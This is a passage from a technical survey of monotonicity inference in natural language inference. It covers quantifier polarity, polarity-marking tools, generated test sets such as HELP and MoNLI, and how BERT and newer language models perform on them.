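### Upward, downward and non-monotone positions

Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models*, treat a sentence as a context with a gap. Taking *dog* out of "A child saw a dog" leaves the context *p*(*x*) = "A child saw a *x*". The position of the gap is:

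- *upward* if *p*(*a*) entails *p*(*b*) whenever *a* ≤ *b*
- *downward* if *p*(*b*) entails *p*(*a*) whenever *a* ≤ *b*
- *non-monotone* if neither holds.

These definitions resemble those of increasing and decreasing functions. The input is an expression, the output is true or false, and true counts as higher than false. In an upward position, raising the input never lowers the output.

Polarity depends largely on quantifiers such as *every* and *no*. A quantifier's first argument is the rest of its noun phrase, and its second is the rest of the clause. In "Every dog barked", these are *dog* and *barked*.

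| Sentence | True when | First argument (*dog*) | Second argument (*barked*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some dog barked | at least one dog barked | upward | upward |
| Every dog barked | no dog failed to bark | downward | upward |
| No dog barked | no dog is among the things that barked | downward | downward |
| Most dogs barked | more than half of the dogs barked | non-monotone | upward |
| Exactly two dogs barked | two dogs barked and no more | non-monotone | non-monotone |

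The first argument of *most* is non-monotone. If, in a group of ten dogs and ten cats, the six large dogs barked and the four small dogs and all the cats were silent, then "most dogs barked" is true, but "most small dogs barked" and "most animals barked" are both false. The second argument is upward monotone. For example, if most Seattleites like to go hiking, then most like to go outdoors (an example from Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026, in *Cognitive Thermometers*).

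*Exactly two* combines *at least two*, which is upward in both arguments, with *at most two*, which is downward in both. "Exactly two dogs barked" doesn't entail that exactly two animals barked, because a fox may have barked too. It also doesn't entail that exactly two small dogs barked, because one of the dogs may have been large.

A program can store this information as a short list with two marks for each quantifier. The list may not need many complicated entries. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) discusses the hypothesis that every simple determiner, in any language, is either monotone or a conjunction of monotone quantifiers, as *exactly two* is. The hypothesis concerns only the second argument, and the first can behave differently, as it does with *most*.

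Some entries are disputable. Chen and Gao's polarity tool, described below, treats the first argument of *few* as non-monotone, while the test set of Yanaka and colleagues treats it as downward. Both choices are defensible because *few* has two readings. If "Few dogs barked" means that the number was small, then the number of small dogs that barked was small too. If it means that the proportion was small, it doesn't follow that few small dogs barked. For example, if ten dogs out of a hundred barked and those ten were the only small dogs, then every small dog barked.

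### Why two downward operators cancel

A position can lie inside the arguments of several quantifiers at once. To find its polarity, a program gives each upward argument a plus sign and each downward argument a minus sign, then multiplies the signs. Two minuses make a plus, just as composing two decreasing functions gives an increasing one. If any of these arguments is non-monotone, the calculus assigns no direction to the position.

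In "No child saw a small dog", *dog* is in the first argument of *a* (plus), and *a small dog* is in the second argument of *no* (minus). The product of plus and minus is minus, so *dog* is in a downward position.

A harder case is "No child who fed every dog that chased a cat slept", where *cat* is two relative clauses deep:

1. *Cat* is in the first argument of *a*: plus.
2. *Dog that chased a cat* is the first argument of *every*: minus.
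3. *Child who fed every dog that chased a cat* is the first argument of *no*: minus.

The product is plus, so replacing *cat* with *animal* should give an entailment, and it does. A child who fed every dog that chased an animal must have fed every dog that chased a cat. So if none of the children who fed every dog that chased a cat slept, none of those who fed every dog that chased an animal slept either.

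Counting negative words wouldn't give the right sign, because *every* contributes a minus even though it doesn't look negative. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (Mikami and Yanaka, 2026) uses the reverse case from Japanese in a test set. The particle *shika* ("only") requires a negative verb form, so *Taro-shika ko-nakatta* contains a negation but means "Only Taro came".

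### The label table

Polarity and the direction of the edit together determine the label:

| Polarity of the position | More general replacement | More specific replacement | Synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | entailment | neutral | entailment |
| Downward | neutral | entailment | entailment |
| Non-monotone | neutral | neutral | entailment |

The entailments in the first two columns follow directly from the definitions. The neutral labels are harder to compute because a program has to rule out both entailment and contradiction.

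The usual definition of an upward position guarantees that replacing a word with a more general one produces an entailed sentence, but it doesn't guarantee that a more specific replacement produces a non-entailed one. Rozanova and colleagues add this second guarantee by using "if and only if" in their definition: *p*(*a*) entails *p*(*b*) exactly when *a* ≤ *b*. This is a good idealisation for most sentences, but not all. In "Every puppy is an animal", *animal* is in an upward position. Replacing it with the more specific *dog* gives "Every puppy is a dog", which is still entailed because it is true by the meaning of *puppy*.

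Contradiction is easier to rule out. Suppose an edit in an upward position replaces *animal* with *dog*. The hypothesis then entails the premise, so both sentences are true whenever the hypothesis is true, and they don't contradict each other. The same argument works for downward positions. The argument fails if the hypothesis can never be true, as when "No cat is a dog" becomes "No cat is an animal".

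No such argument exists for non-monotone positions. "Exactly one of the two dogs is a poodle" becomes a contradiction if *dog* replaces *poodle*. All these exceptions come from sentences about what words mean, which a program that edits photo captions will rarely encounter. Test sets whose only labels are entailment and non-entailment avoid the choice between neutral and contradiction.

For "No child saw a small dog", the table gives the labels shown earlier: neutral if *dog* becomes *animal*, and entailment if it becomes *brown dog*. Here it is applied to two harder sentences:

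| Premise | Polarity | Edit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No child who fed every dog that chased a cat slept | upward | *cat* becomes *animal* | entailment |
| | | *cat* becomes *black cat* | neutral |
| Exactly two children saw a dog | non-monotone | *dog* becomes *animal* | neutral (a third child may have seen a cat) |
| | | *dog* becomes *small dog* | neutral (one child may have seen only a large dog) |

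If each edit in a series gives an entailment, the last sentence follows from the first. *NeuralLog* (Chen, Gao and Moss, 2021) uses this to solve NLI items instead of generating them. It searches for a chain of entailments from premise to hypothesis, deleting modifiers in upward positions and inserting them in downward ones. A single step that does not give an entailment can change the label of the whole chain. "A person is eating" contradicts "No person is eating", but it is neutral towards "No tall person is eating", because the person may be short.

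### Swapping premise and hypothesis

A program can get a second item from each pair by swapping the two sentences. "A child saw a dog" entails "A child saw an animal", but the swapped pair is neutral. The swap reverses the direction of the edit without changing the polarity of the position, so the correct label is in the other column of the table. In a downward position, "No child saw an animal" entails "No child saw a dog", and the swapped pair is also neutral.

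Synonyms are an exception. Rozanova and colleagues give *couch* and *sofa* as an example. Each is ≤ the other, so the sentences entail each other whatever the polarity. A contradiction also stays a contradiction after a swap, because whether two sentences can both be true doesn't depend on their order. A neutral pair from an upward or downward position normally becomes an entailment when swapped, but one from a non-monotone position usually stays neutral.

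### Tools that mark polarity

A program must find the polarity of each position before it can apply the table to naturally written sentences. Hu and Moss (2018) introduced a tool for this, ccg2mono, in *Polarity Computations in Flexible Categorial Grammar*. It takes a categorial-grammar parse and marks the words' types with a plus, a minus or a dot (for non-monotone). *Every*, for example, has a minus for its noun and a plus for the verb phrase.

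The program then makes two passes over the tree. The first goes from the words to the top, combining the signs. The second marks the whole sentence as upward and goes back down to the words, reversing the mark at each minus. In "No man that likes every dog sleeps", *no* makes *man*, *likes* and *sleeps* downward. The minus from *every* reverses the mark again, so *dog* is upward. In "Every man and no woman sleeps", *every* makes *sleeps* upward and *no* makes it downward, so the program marks it as non-monotone.

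ccg2mono marks adjectives with a plus, so it treats a small dog as a small animal because a dog is an animal. This inference can fail for words like *small*.

Hu and Moss proved that the upward and downward marks are correct if the parse and the word list are correct. They haven't proved that the tool finds every such mark, and it could mark a position as non-monotone when it is actually upward or downward. A test generator using that mark would then wrongly label a true entailment "neutral".

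Parsing errors cause more trouble in practice. In "No dog who chased a cat died", the parser combined *no* with *dog* before attaching the relative clause, which put the clause outside the first argument of *no*. Hu and Moss repaired such trees by hand when the errors were systematic.

Chen and Gao (2021), in *Monotonicity Marking from Universal Dependency Trees*, use dependency parses instead, because dependency parsers have more training data and are more accurate. Their program turns the parse into a tree with two branches at each node, then works down from the top. Each node takes the mark of the node above unless a rule for its grammatical relation, or for a particular word, changes it. In "All dogs eat apples", the rule for *all* marks *dogs* as downward and leaves *eat* and *apples* upward. The rule for *no* also reverses the marks in the rest of the clause. Verbs such as *refuse*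 reverse the marks on whatever depends on them.

The table compares the tools on sentences that Hu and Moss wrote and marked by hand for *An Automatic Monotonicity Annotation Tool Based on CCG Trees* (2020). NatLog is an older tool in Stanford's CoreNLP software.

| Method | Words marked correctly | Sentences with every word correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mark everything upward | 51.0% | 5.4% |
| NatLog | about 70% | 28.0% |
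| ccg2mono | 76.0% | 44.6% |
| Chen and Gao | 96.5% | 87.5% |

An edit usually depends on the polarity of one position, so the first column matters more for generating items. An accuracy of 96.5% means that about one position in thirty has the wrong mark. Accuracy may be lower on other text, because the set has only 56 sentences and Chen and Gao consulted ccg2mono's output when they extended their list of quantifiers. On the other hand, the set includes difficult sentences by design, and the parser behind ccg2mono produced wrong trees for 11 of them.

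Bare numbers were hard for all three tools. In "A dog ate 2 rotten biscuits", *2* could mean "exactly two" or "at least two". The polarity depends on which is meant, and a parse doesn't contain that information.

*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) uses a much simpler method. It takes a list of words such as *no*, *without* and *most*, and estimates from a dependency parse how much of the sentence each one affects. The method doesn't multiply signs, so it can't handle nested operators in general. It still agreed with the published polarity of the edited position on 88.3% of the 5,382 items in MED, a test set of monotonicity inferences. This figure may be somewhat high, because Choi revised the rules twice against MED before measuring it. The most common error, with 300 cases, was marking a downward position as upward.

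Choi also ran the program on 3,113 hypotheses from SNLI and MultiNLI, chosen because the original annotators had disagreed about them. The program found no downward or non-monotone trigger in 82% of them. A hand check of 150 of these found one listed trigger that the program had missed. Most positions in such data would be upward, so a model trained on it could do well by treating every position as upward.

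### A test set generated from a grammar

In *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020) avoided parsing by generating the sentences themselves. They wanted to know whether a model that has learned some combinations of quantifiers and edits generalizes to the rest.

Their context-free grammar, a set of rules for building phrases out of smaller ones, is small:

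- A sentence is a noun phrase and an intransitive verb, as in "Some dogs ran".
- A noun phrase is a quantifier and a noun, optionally followed by a relative clause.
- A relative clause contains a transitive verb and another noun phrase, which can have a relative clause of its own.

The last rule allows sentences of any depth. Depth 1 has no relative clause, depth 2 has one, and so on up to depth 5. The vocabulary includes ten animal nouns, ten intransitive verbs and ten transitive verbs. With so few words, the researchers could choose the hypernyms by hand, and the program did not need to infer word senses.

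Of the eight quantifiers, *some*, *a few*, *at least three* and *more than three* are upward in both arguments, while *no*, *few*, *at most three* and *less than three* are downward in both. The set excludes *every*, *most* and *exactly*, so a model never has to learn that a quantifier can behave differently in its two arguments.

Seven replacement functions turn a premise into a hypothesis. Each uses an ordered pair of expressions, and the program can replace either one with the other:

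| Function | More specific | More general |
|---|---|---|
| Hyponym | dogs | animals |
| Adjective | small dogs | dogs |
| Prepositional phrase | dogs in the park | dogs |
| Relative clause | dogs which ate dinner | dogs |
| Adverb | ran quickly | ran |
| Disjunction | ran | ran or walked |
| Conjunction | ran and barked | ran |

The program computes the label from the polarity of the position and the direction of the replacement. For example, it changes "Few lions that hurt at most three small dogs walked" by deleting *small*. *Few* and *at most three* each reverse the polarity, so the position is upward. Deleting *small* makes the phrase more general, so the label is entailment. The items are split evenly between entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%.

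To check the labels, Yanaka and colleagues translated each pair into logical formulas and gave them to Vampire, a program that searches for proofs. Vampire's results matched the computed labels for every pair. This is good evidence that the code multiplied the signs correctly, but weaker evidence that the labels are right for English, because the formulas contain some of the same assumptions. For example, the formula for *few* is a negated existence claim that makes both arguments downward, so the check couldn't reveal labels that are wrong under the proportional reading.

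### Unseen combinations and the fronted adverb

The first experiment used sentences of depth 1. The smallest training set paired one quantifier with all seven replacements, and one replacement with all eight quantifiers. Every quantifier and every replacement therefore appeared in training, but most combinations didn't. A model might be trained on "Some small dogs ran" changed to "Some dogs ran", and on "No animals ran" changed to "No dogs ran", then tested on whether "No dogs ran" entails "No small dogs ran".

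The researchers trained BERT, a 2018 language model, further on these items, and it scored about 75% on the unseen combinations. Two older kinds of network, an LSTM and a tree-structured LSTM, scored about 50%. BERT reached 100% when the training set also included one upward and one downward quantifier with all seven replacements.

BERT's 100% accuracy doesn't show that it had mastered the label table for these quantifiers, because every quantifier in that test was in the same place. Yanaka and colleagues also put an adverb at the front of both sentences, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran" and "Slowly, several dogs ran". The adverb doesn't affect the label, and the training data already contained the words, but accuracy fell substantially for all three models. It also fell when a prepositional phrase such as *near the shore* opened the sentences, and when the edit was in the object instead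 of the subject. Yanaka and colleagues conclude that the models relied on the beginning of the sentences to predict the label, so BERT had apparently learned something about quantifiers in a particular place.

### Greater depth

The next table gives BERT's accuracy at each depth after different kinds of training. The last row is for BERT trained only on MultiNLI.

| Training data | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
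|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 100% | 44.1% | 47.6% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| Depths 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% | 75.2% | 55.0% | 49.9% |
| Depths 1 to 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.9% | 53.5% |
| Depths 1 to 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.1% |
| Depth 3 only | 49.6% | 49.8% | 100% | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| MultiNLI only | 46.9% | 46.2% | 46.8% | 48.5% | 48.9% |

When its training data included at least two depths, BERT did fairly well on examples one level deeper than it had seen, but fell to about chance beyond that. The one-level gains varied a good deal between training runs, with standard deviations of about 10 points in two of the three cases. A model that had learned to multiply signs should handle the extra levels, since each only adds another factor.

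The row for depth 3 is stronger evidence against a general rule. Sentences of depth 3 contain the same kinds of quantifiers and edits as simpler sentences, yet BERT scored at chance on the simpler ones. A person who can work out the answer for three nested noun phrases could also work it out for "No dogs ran".

On a test that is half upward and half downward, a model can score about 50% either by guessing or by treating all positions as upward. Rozanova and colleagues, summarising earlier work, describe models trained on MultiNLI as doing the latter. Such a model would get nearly all the upward items right and nearly all the downward items wrong, so separate scores for the two polarities would distinguish it from one that guesses.

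Yanaka and colleagues report separate scores for some conditions and conclude that BERT and the LSTM were worse at downward inferences. For BERT trained on depths 1 and 2, accuracy at depth 3 was 80.5% on upward items and 71.2% on downward ones. The corresponding figures for depth 4, 86.8% and 85.8%, can't be right as published because both are higher than the overall score of 77.9%.

When BERT was trained on MultiNLI together with the generated items for depths 1 and 2, its accuracy on MultiNLI was almost unchanged (84.4% instead of 84.6%), but its accuracy on generated items of depth 3 fell from 75.2% to 67.8%. The new mistakes tended to be on entailments whose hypothesis contains a phrase missing from the premise, such as an added adjective under *no*. In ordinary NLI data, added detail usually means that the hypothesis doesn't follow.

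### Newer models

BERT is far smaller than current language models and was trained on a narrow set of sentences in these experiments, so the results are weak evidence of what a current model can do. As late as 2023, *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* reported low accuracy on a group of simple inferences that included "Jack isn't an animal", which entails "Jack isn't a dog". Three studies from 2026 test parts of the calculation on newer models, but none varies the depth of embedding as Yanaka and colleagues did.

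*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of the sign rule. Each prompt gives an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". Each of these sentences has a sign, plus if it is affirmative and minus if it is negative. If the two describe the same event, the claim is true when the product of their signs is plus and false when it is minus. If they describe different events, the answer is "cannot be determined".

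Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was almost always right when the events matched. Phi-4 Mini did less well with negation, scoring 90.5% when only the assumption was negative. With two irrelevant assumptions added, Qwen3-8B scored 98.9% and Phi-4 Mini scored 89.4%. Four of seven small models scored below 60% when the events differed. These models failed to recognise that information was missing, but they may still handle signs correctly.

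Doan and colleagues also looked for the signs inside the two models. They replaced the part of a model's internal state that seemed to carry the claim's sign with the same part from another prompt. Even in their hardest control comparison, Qwen3-8B then gave the answer predicted by the sign rule 88.1% of the time. This suggests that the model represents the sign separately and uses it. But the task has at most one negation per sentence and no quantifiers, so this result doesn't show that the model can combine nested operators.

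To combine them, a model also has to identify how much of a sentence each operator affects. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) gave models ten worked examples and asked them to identify the words affected by *not*, *no* or *n't*. Qwen3-4B was right 76.0% of the time when copying out the words, 69.8% when bracketing them, and 32.6% when giving only the last one. A model that can copy out the whole phrase should be able to give its last word, so the low score probably reflects difficulty learning the format from examples.

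Mikami and Yanaka tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.2, along with several open ones. Their Japanese items include hypernym and modifier edits. For example, adding "in the faculty of literature" to "Even freshmen are attending" makes the hypothesis neutral. The models did well on straightforward items and gave consistent answers when the content words changed. They often made confident mistakes on sentences that look alike but differ in meaning, such as the one with *shika* and its counterpart "Taro did not come". Monotonicity edits are only a small part of the set, so the overall results are indirect evidence about them.

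## Replacing a word with a more general or more specific one

The simplest edit that the label table covers replaces one noun or verb with a hypernym or a hyponym from WordNet. This hypernym operator has five steps:

1. Choose a noun or verb in the sentence.
2. Decide which WordNet sense it has there.
3. Choose a direction, up to hypernyms or down to hyponyms, and a number of links, *k*. Follow *k* links in that direction and take a word from the set at the end.
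4. Put the new word in place of the old one.
5. Repair the article and the ending, so that "a dog" becomes "an animal" and *dogs* becomes *animals*.

The program then looks up the label in the label table. In "A child saw a small dog", *child*, *saw* and *dog* are all in upward positions. Changing *a child* to *no child* makes all three positions downward.

| Edit | Direction | Premise: "A child saw a small dog" | Premise: "No child saw a small dog" |
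|---|---|---|---|
| *child* becomes *person* | up | entailment | neutral |
| *child* becomes *toddler* | down | neutral | entailment |
| *saw* becomes *perceived* | up | entailment | neutral |
| *saw* becomes *glimpsed* | down | neutral | entailment |
| *dog* becomes *animal* | up | entailment | neutral |
| *dog* becomes *poodle* | down | neutral | entailment |

The last two rows depend on the assumption that a small dog is a small animal and that a small poodle is a small dog. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) treats this step as a separate inference for models to judge.

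It is hard to choose how many links to climb, partly because a word can have more than one hypernym. WordNet gives *dog* two, *domestic animal* and *canine*. *Animal* is two links up by the first route and seven by the second, so a program that always climbs two links could produce either *animal* or *carnivore*. The longer route also passes through *placental*, and both routes end at *entity*. "A child saw a small entity" follows from the original, but hardly anyone would write it. If a model gets such an item wrong, the odd word may be the cause, so the error is weak evidence about how well the model handles entailment. A program can avoid most of these words by accepting only replacements that are common in ordinary text.

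The correct label also depends on polarity. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in language models' knowledge, pairs hypernyms with entailment and hyponyms with neutral, the labels they usually go with. Used alone, this rule would label all of the table's first column correctly and all of its second column incorrectly.

### HELP

*HELP* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) used the operator to make training data. NLI models of the time did badly on downward inferences, and it was unclear whether this was because of the models themselves or their training data, which contained few such inferences. FraCaS has some, but it is far too small to train on.

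Their program starts from sentences in the Parallel Meaning Bank, a collection of texts with grammatical and semantic annotations that people have fully or partly checked. It finds operators by their semantic tags, which mark a word's logical role. One tag covers *no*, *not*, *neither* and *without*, for example, and another covers *if*, *when* and *unless*. The program uses a categorial-grammar parse to find the operator's arguments and works out their polarity, reversing it if the phrase already lies in a downward position. It then replaces a word in one of the arguments with a hypernym or hyponym, or deletes a modifier or one side of an *and* or *or*. It takes word senses from the annotations where possible and otherwise uses the Lesk algorithm.

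The program also adds a swapped version of each entailment, so the presence of *no* doesn't reveal the label. This produces about 36,000 pairs, including 21,192 in the downward section.

Yanaka and colleagues checked 500 random sentence pairs and judged 146 unnatural. In one example, "You have no driving experience" became "You have no driving happening". In another, "If there's no water, there's no whisky" became "If there's no facility, there's no whisky". WordNet lists both replacements as hypernyms, but for different senses of the original words: *experience* as an event that someone lives through, and *water* as a water supply.

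The wrong sense also makes the whisky item's label incorrect. *If* and *no* cancel, so *water* is in an upward position, where a more general word should give an entailment. But *facility* isn't more general than the water that goes into whisky. (HELP lists this item as downward, so its downward section apparently includes sentences where two downward operators cancel.) Yanaka and colleagues kept the unnatural pairs because they wanted training data. In a test set, errors like these would make the scores hard to interpret.

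They trained three models on MultiNLI with and without HELP. For comparison, they also added 500,000 pairs that other researchers had generated from a small grammar. Those pairs combine several quantifiers but don't replace words with hypernyms. The table gives BERT's results on MultiNLI and on the GLUE diagnostic set, a small collection of difficult inferences. The diagnostic scores are Matthews correlations multiplied by 100. A perfect model scores 100, a model whose answers are unrelated to the gold labels scores about 0, and a negative score means the answers tend to be systematically wrong.

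| Training data | Upward (30 items) | Downward (30) | Non-monotone (22) | Conjunction (32) | Disjunction (38) | MultiNLI accuracy (matched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 50.4 | −67.5 | 23.1 | 52.5 | −6.1 | 84.6% |
| MultiNLI and the quantifier pairs | 59.6 | −49.3 | 14.0 | 62.1 | −18.8 | 78.4% |
| MultiNLI and HELP | 67.0 | 29.8 | 47.9 | 72.1 | −4.1 | 84.4% |

Training on HELP raised BERT's downward score by 97 points with almost no loss on MultiNLI, although HELP is less than a tenth the size of the quantifier set. The test has only 30 downward items, so the exact figures mean little, but the improvement is probably real because the other two models also went from below zero to above 20. Yanaka and colleagues credit the careful choice of inferences in HELP. Its use of sentences from real text may also have helped.

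Disjunction hardly improved. Many of the items that every model got wrong were neutral pairs whose hypothesis contains no new words, as when the premise is "He is either in London or in Paris" and the hypothesis is "He is in London". Others were entailments that add words, such as a relative clause after *I don't want*. A model that relies on word overlap will get both kinds wrong. Yanaka and colleagues doubt that more data would help, because HELP already contains about 21,000 problems of these kinds. But only 438 of its pairs are in the disjunction section, so a lack of data remains a plausible explanation for the disjunction results.

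### MoNLI

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, avoided unnatural sentences by making the edits by hand. To build their dataset, MoNLI, they picked random sentences from SNLI, chose a noun in each, and looked up its hypernyms and hyponyms in WordNet. They kept a replacement only if it occurred in SNLI's training data and the new sentence was grammatical and coherent.

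Each replacement produced two items, one for each order of the two sentences. For example, replacing "plants" with "flowers" turns "The three children are not holding plants" into "The three children are not holding flowers". The first sentence entails the second, and the reverse pair is neutral, so exactly half of the items are entailments. The edited word is in the scope of *not* in 1,202 items and is not affected by any downward operator in the other 1,476.

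Because the sentences and words come from SNLI, unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain why a model trained on SNLI fails. The table gives the accuracy of four such models before and after further training on negated MoNLI items. CBOW and BiLSTM are simple baselines, and ESIM was close to the best models before BERT.

| Model | SNLI | MoNLI without *not* | MoNLI with *not* | SNLI after further training | MoNLI with *not* after further training |
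|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9% | 64.6% | 22.9% | 65.9% | 95.5% |
| BiLSTM | 81.6% | 73.2% | 37.9% | 74.6% | 93.5% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 86.6% | 39.4% | 56.9% | 96.2% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% | 90.5% | 90.0% |

BERT got about 26 of the 1,202 negated items right (2.2%), while random guessing would get about 600. A model can be wrong this often only if it consistently follows a wrong rule.

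The most likely rule is that the models ignore *not*. Removing *not* from both sentences of an item reverses its gold label, so a model that ignores the word and scores *p* on the plain items should score 1 − *p* on the negated ones. This predicts 5.6% for BERT on the negated items, close to its actual 2.2%. It predicts 13.4% for ESIM, which scored 39.4%, so ESIM seems to have followed the rule less consistently.

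A model that answered "contradiction", SNLI's third label, to every item with *not* would also score about zero. This explanation seems less likely, because *not* occurs in both sentences and so doesn't create a contrast between them, but the accuracy figure alone can't rule it out.

BERT had little chance to learn the right rule from SNLI, where only 38 examples have negation in both sentences. MultiNLI has about 18,000 such examples, but adding it to the training data hardly changed the results. Geiger and colleagues point out that these examples may not require the kind of inference that MoNLI tests.

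For the further training, Geiger and colleagues split the negated items into training and test parts that shared no edited words. If a model memorised in training that "not holding plants" entails "not holding flowers", this wouldn't help it with dogs and poodles. BERT scored 90.0% on the test part and kept its accuracy on SNLI. ESIM scored higher on the negated items but lost 31 points on SNLI.

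This is good evidence, with some limits, that BERT could apply the reversal to new words. The test part has only 200 items built on six general words, and *dog* and *building* account for 152 of them. A version of BERT with no pretraining still scored 62.3%, so the items probably contain some artifacts. Since all the items in both parts contain *not*, a model could also pass by reversing every hypernym inference, even in sentences without negation. BERT's high SNLI score counts against this, because many entailments in SNLI go from a specific word to a general one. Testing it again on the plain MoNLI items would have been a more direct check. Experiments on the model's internal states, discussed later, are also relevant.

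### Generic sentences

The operator works only if the program can identify the polarity. Generic sentences, which describe a kind of thing without a quantifier, make this difficult. Li and colleagues illustrate the hypernym edit in Sentence Smith by changing "Penguins can't fly" to "Birds can't fly". The second sentence doesn't follow from the first, even though every penguin is a bird.

A plural noun without a quantifier (a bare plural) can have at least two meanings. "Dogs barked" normally means that some dogs barked, so *dogs* is in an upward position and the sentence entails "Animals barked". "Dogs bark" is about dogs in general and doesn't entail that animals in general bark. A program that treats every bare plural as if it began with *some* will label the penguin item "entailment".

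Treating it as *all* doesn't work either, because a generic sentence allows exceptions. "All birds can fly" would entail "Penguins can fly", but "Birds can fly" doesn't. The position is non-monotone, so the label table gives "neutral" for both directions. An annotator might still label the change from "birds" to "owls" as entailment, because someone who learns that birds can fly will reasonably expect owls to fly unless told otherwise.

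*Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) tests inferences that hold by default but allow exceptions. The test starts with generics a model accepts, such as "Birds fly". The researchers then tell the model that penguins don't fly and ask again whether birds fly. The answer should still be yes. In control versions, the added sentence is "Owls fly" or an irrelevant fact about hoes, which shows whether the model changes its answer because of the exception or would do so after any extra sentence.

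*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports on longer arguments built from generics. Models with overall accuracy above 90% had no trouble with extra premises and generally handled negation well. However, without worked examples, GPT-4o scored at or below chance on three of the patterns with negation. These tests concern default reasoning, so they don't show whether a model would give the right label after a hypernym edit to a generic sentence. It is safest for a test generator to skip bare plurals unless the sentence clearly describes a particular event.

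### Beliefs and searches

Verbs such as *believe* and *look for* cause a different problem. Suppose the premise is "Ann believes that a dolphin is in the bay". The premise has no downward operator, so a program would mark *dolphin* as upward and label the hypothesis "Ann believes that a mammal is in the bay" as an entailment. But Ann may think that dolphins are fish. The label is correct only if people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Logicians often assume this for simplicity, but it is false.

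The entailment is less clear with verbs like *look for*, *want* and *need*. "A child is looking for a dog" entails "A child is looking for an animal" if the second sentence only describes what kind of thing the child hopes to find. It doesn't if the second sentence means that any animal would do, since a child who wants a dog may not want a snake. With *No child* at the start, the uncertain entailment runs the other way, from "No child is looking for an animal" to "No child is looking for a dog".

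HELP searches for operators such as quantifiers, negation and conditionals, but not for verbs of this kind. A program can keep a list of such verbs and skip whatever depends on them. This loses some usable sentences but avoids assigning labels that competent speakers would dispute.

### What newer models do with hypernyms

There is little direct evidence on current models. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) ran MoNLI on models from the time of GPT-3 and concluded that the models could not reason under negation. But earlier work had found that language models did little better than chance on ordinary NLI without worked examples, so the result may have little to do with negation. The 2026 studies of negation described earlier don't cover hypernyms. Doan and colleagues say their account doesn't cover monotonicity, and Yanaka and Yamamoto leave polarity for future work.

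Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found that general words tend to be more common than specific ones, which could give a model a shortcut on hypernym edits. Among WordNet's verb pairs, such as *talk* and *whisper*, the hypernyms were on average about three times as frequent as the hyponyms. A model could therefore answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has the more common verb, without knowing which verb is more general.

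To test whether models do this, Cheng and colleagues split an existing NLI test set in two. In one part, the more common verb is in the hypothesis for entailments and in the premise for other items, as the shortcut predicts. In the other part, these positions are reversed. The table gives each model's AUC (50 for guessing, 100 for a perfect model) before and after further training on NLI data.

| Model | Shortcut works | Shortcut fails | Shortcut works, after training | Shortcut fails, after training |
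|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

For the two smaller models, nearly all the gain from training was on items where the shortcut works. However, the two parts contain different items, and entailments from a common verb to a rarer one may be harder for other reasons. Hypernym edits under *no* would be a cleaner test, because they use the same pair of words and reverse the answer. The shortcut may also have contributed to BERT's 94.4% on the plain MoNLI items, but it is unlikely to explain the whole score, because the more general word is often the less common one. *Mammal*, for example, is much less common than *dog*.

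*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extends Sentence Smith to more than 275 languages. It tests whether an embedding model rates the translation of an English sentence as closer to the original than to an edited version of the English. Negation was the easiest edit for the models in all three datasets. Hypernyms, antonyms and role swaps were harder, and about equally hard. These results are based on a separate accuracy for each edit, unlike the percentages published for Sentence Smith.

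As in Sentence Smith, though, the filter tends to remove ordinary hypernym edits. It rejects an edited sentence if an NLI model gives entailment a probability above 80% in either direction. Michail and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with hypernym edits. Out of 1,012 English sentences in one dataset, only 216 produced a hypernym edit that passed, compared with 558 for negation.

### Whether models find the more general claim more probable

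If one claim entails another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this requirement entailment monotonicity. Researchers can also use general and specific versions of a sentence to test it, by asking a model for the probability of each and checking the order. For example, "A child saw an animal" can't be less probable than "A child saw a dog". The word *no* reverses the order, so "No child saw an animal" can't be more probable than "No child saw a dog".

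*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) uses 517 claims whose truth is uncertain, along with a more general and a more specific version of each. GPT-4o wrote the claims and both versions, and the researchers checked them by hand. One claim is that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Adding that they are more than twice as tall would make the claim more specific, but too obviously false to be a useful test, so the researchers wanted versions close to the original in probability.

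When asked directly for probabilities, GPT-4o rated the general version more probable than the original in 74% of cases, and the specific version less probable in 66%. The averages for all seven models were 72% and 58%. Other ways of obtaining the probabilities raised the best scores to about 83% and 76%.

These scores probably make the models look less coherent than they were. Freedman and Toni required the two probabilities to differ, so a model that gave both versions 70% failed. They argue that the real probabilities always differ in their data. But a model that rounds to the nearest 5% or 10% will often give two close claims the same number, which doesn't violate the laws of probability. The published scores don't separate these ties from cases where the order was wrong.

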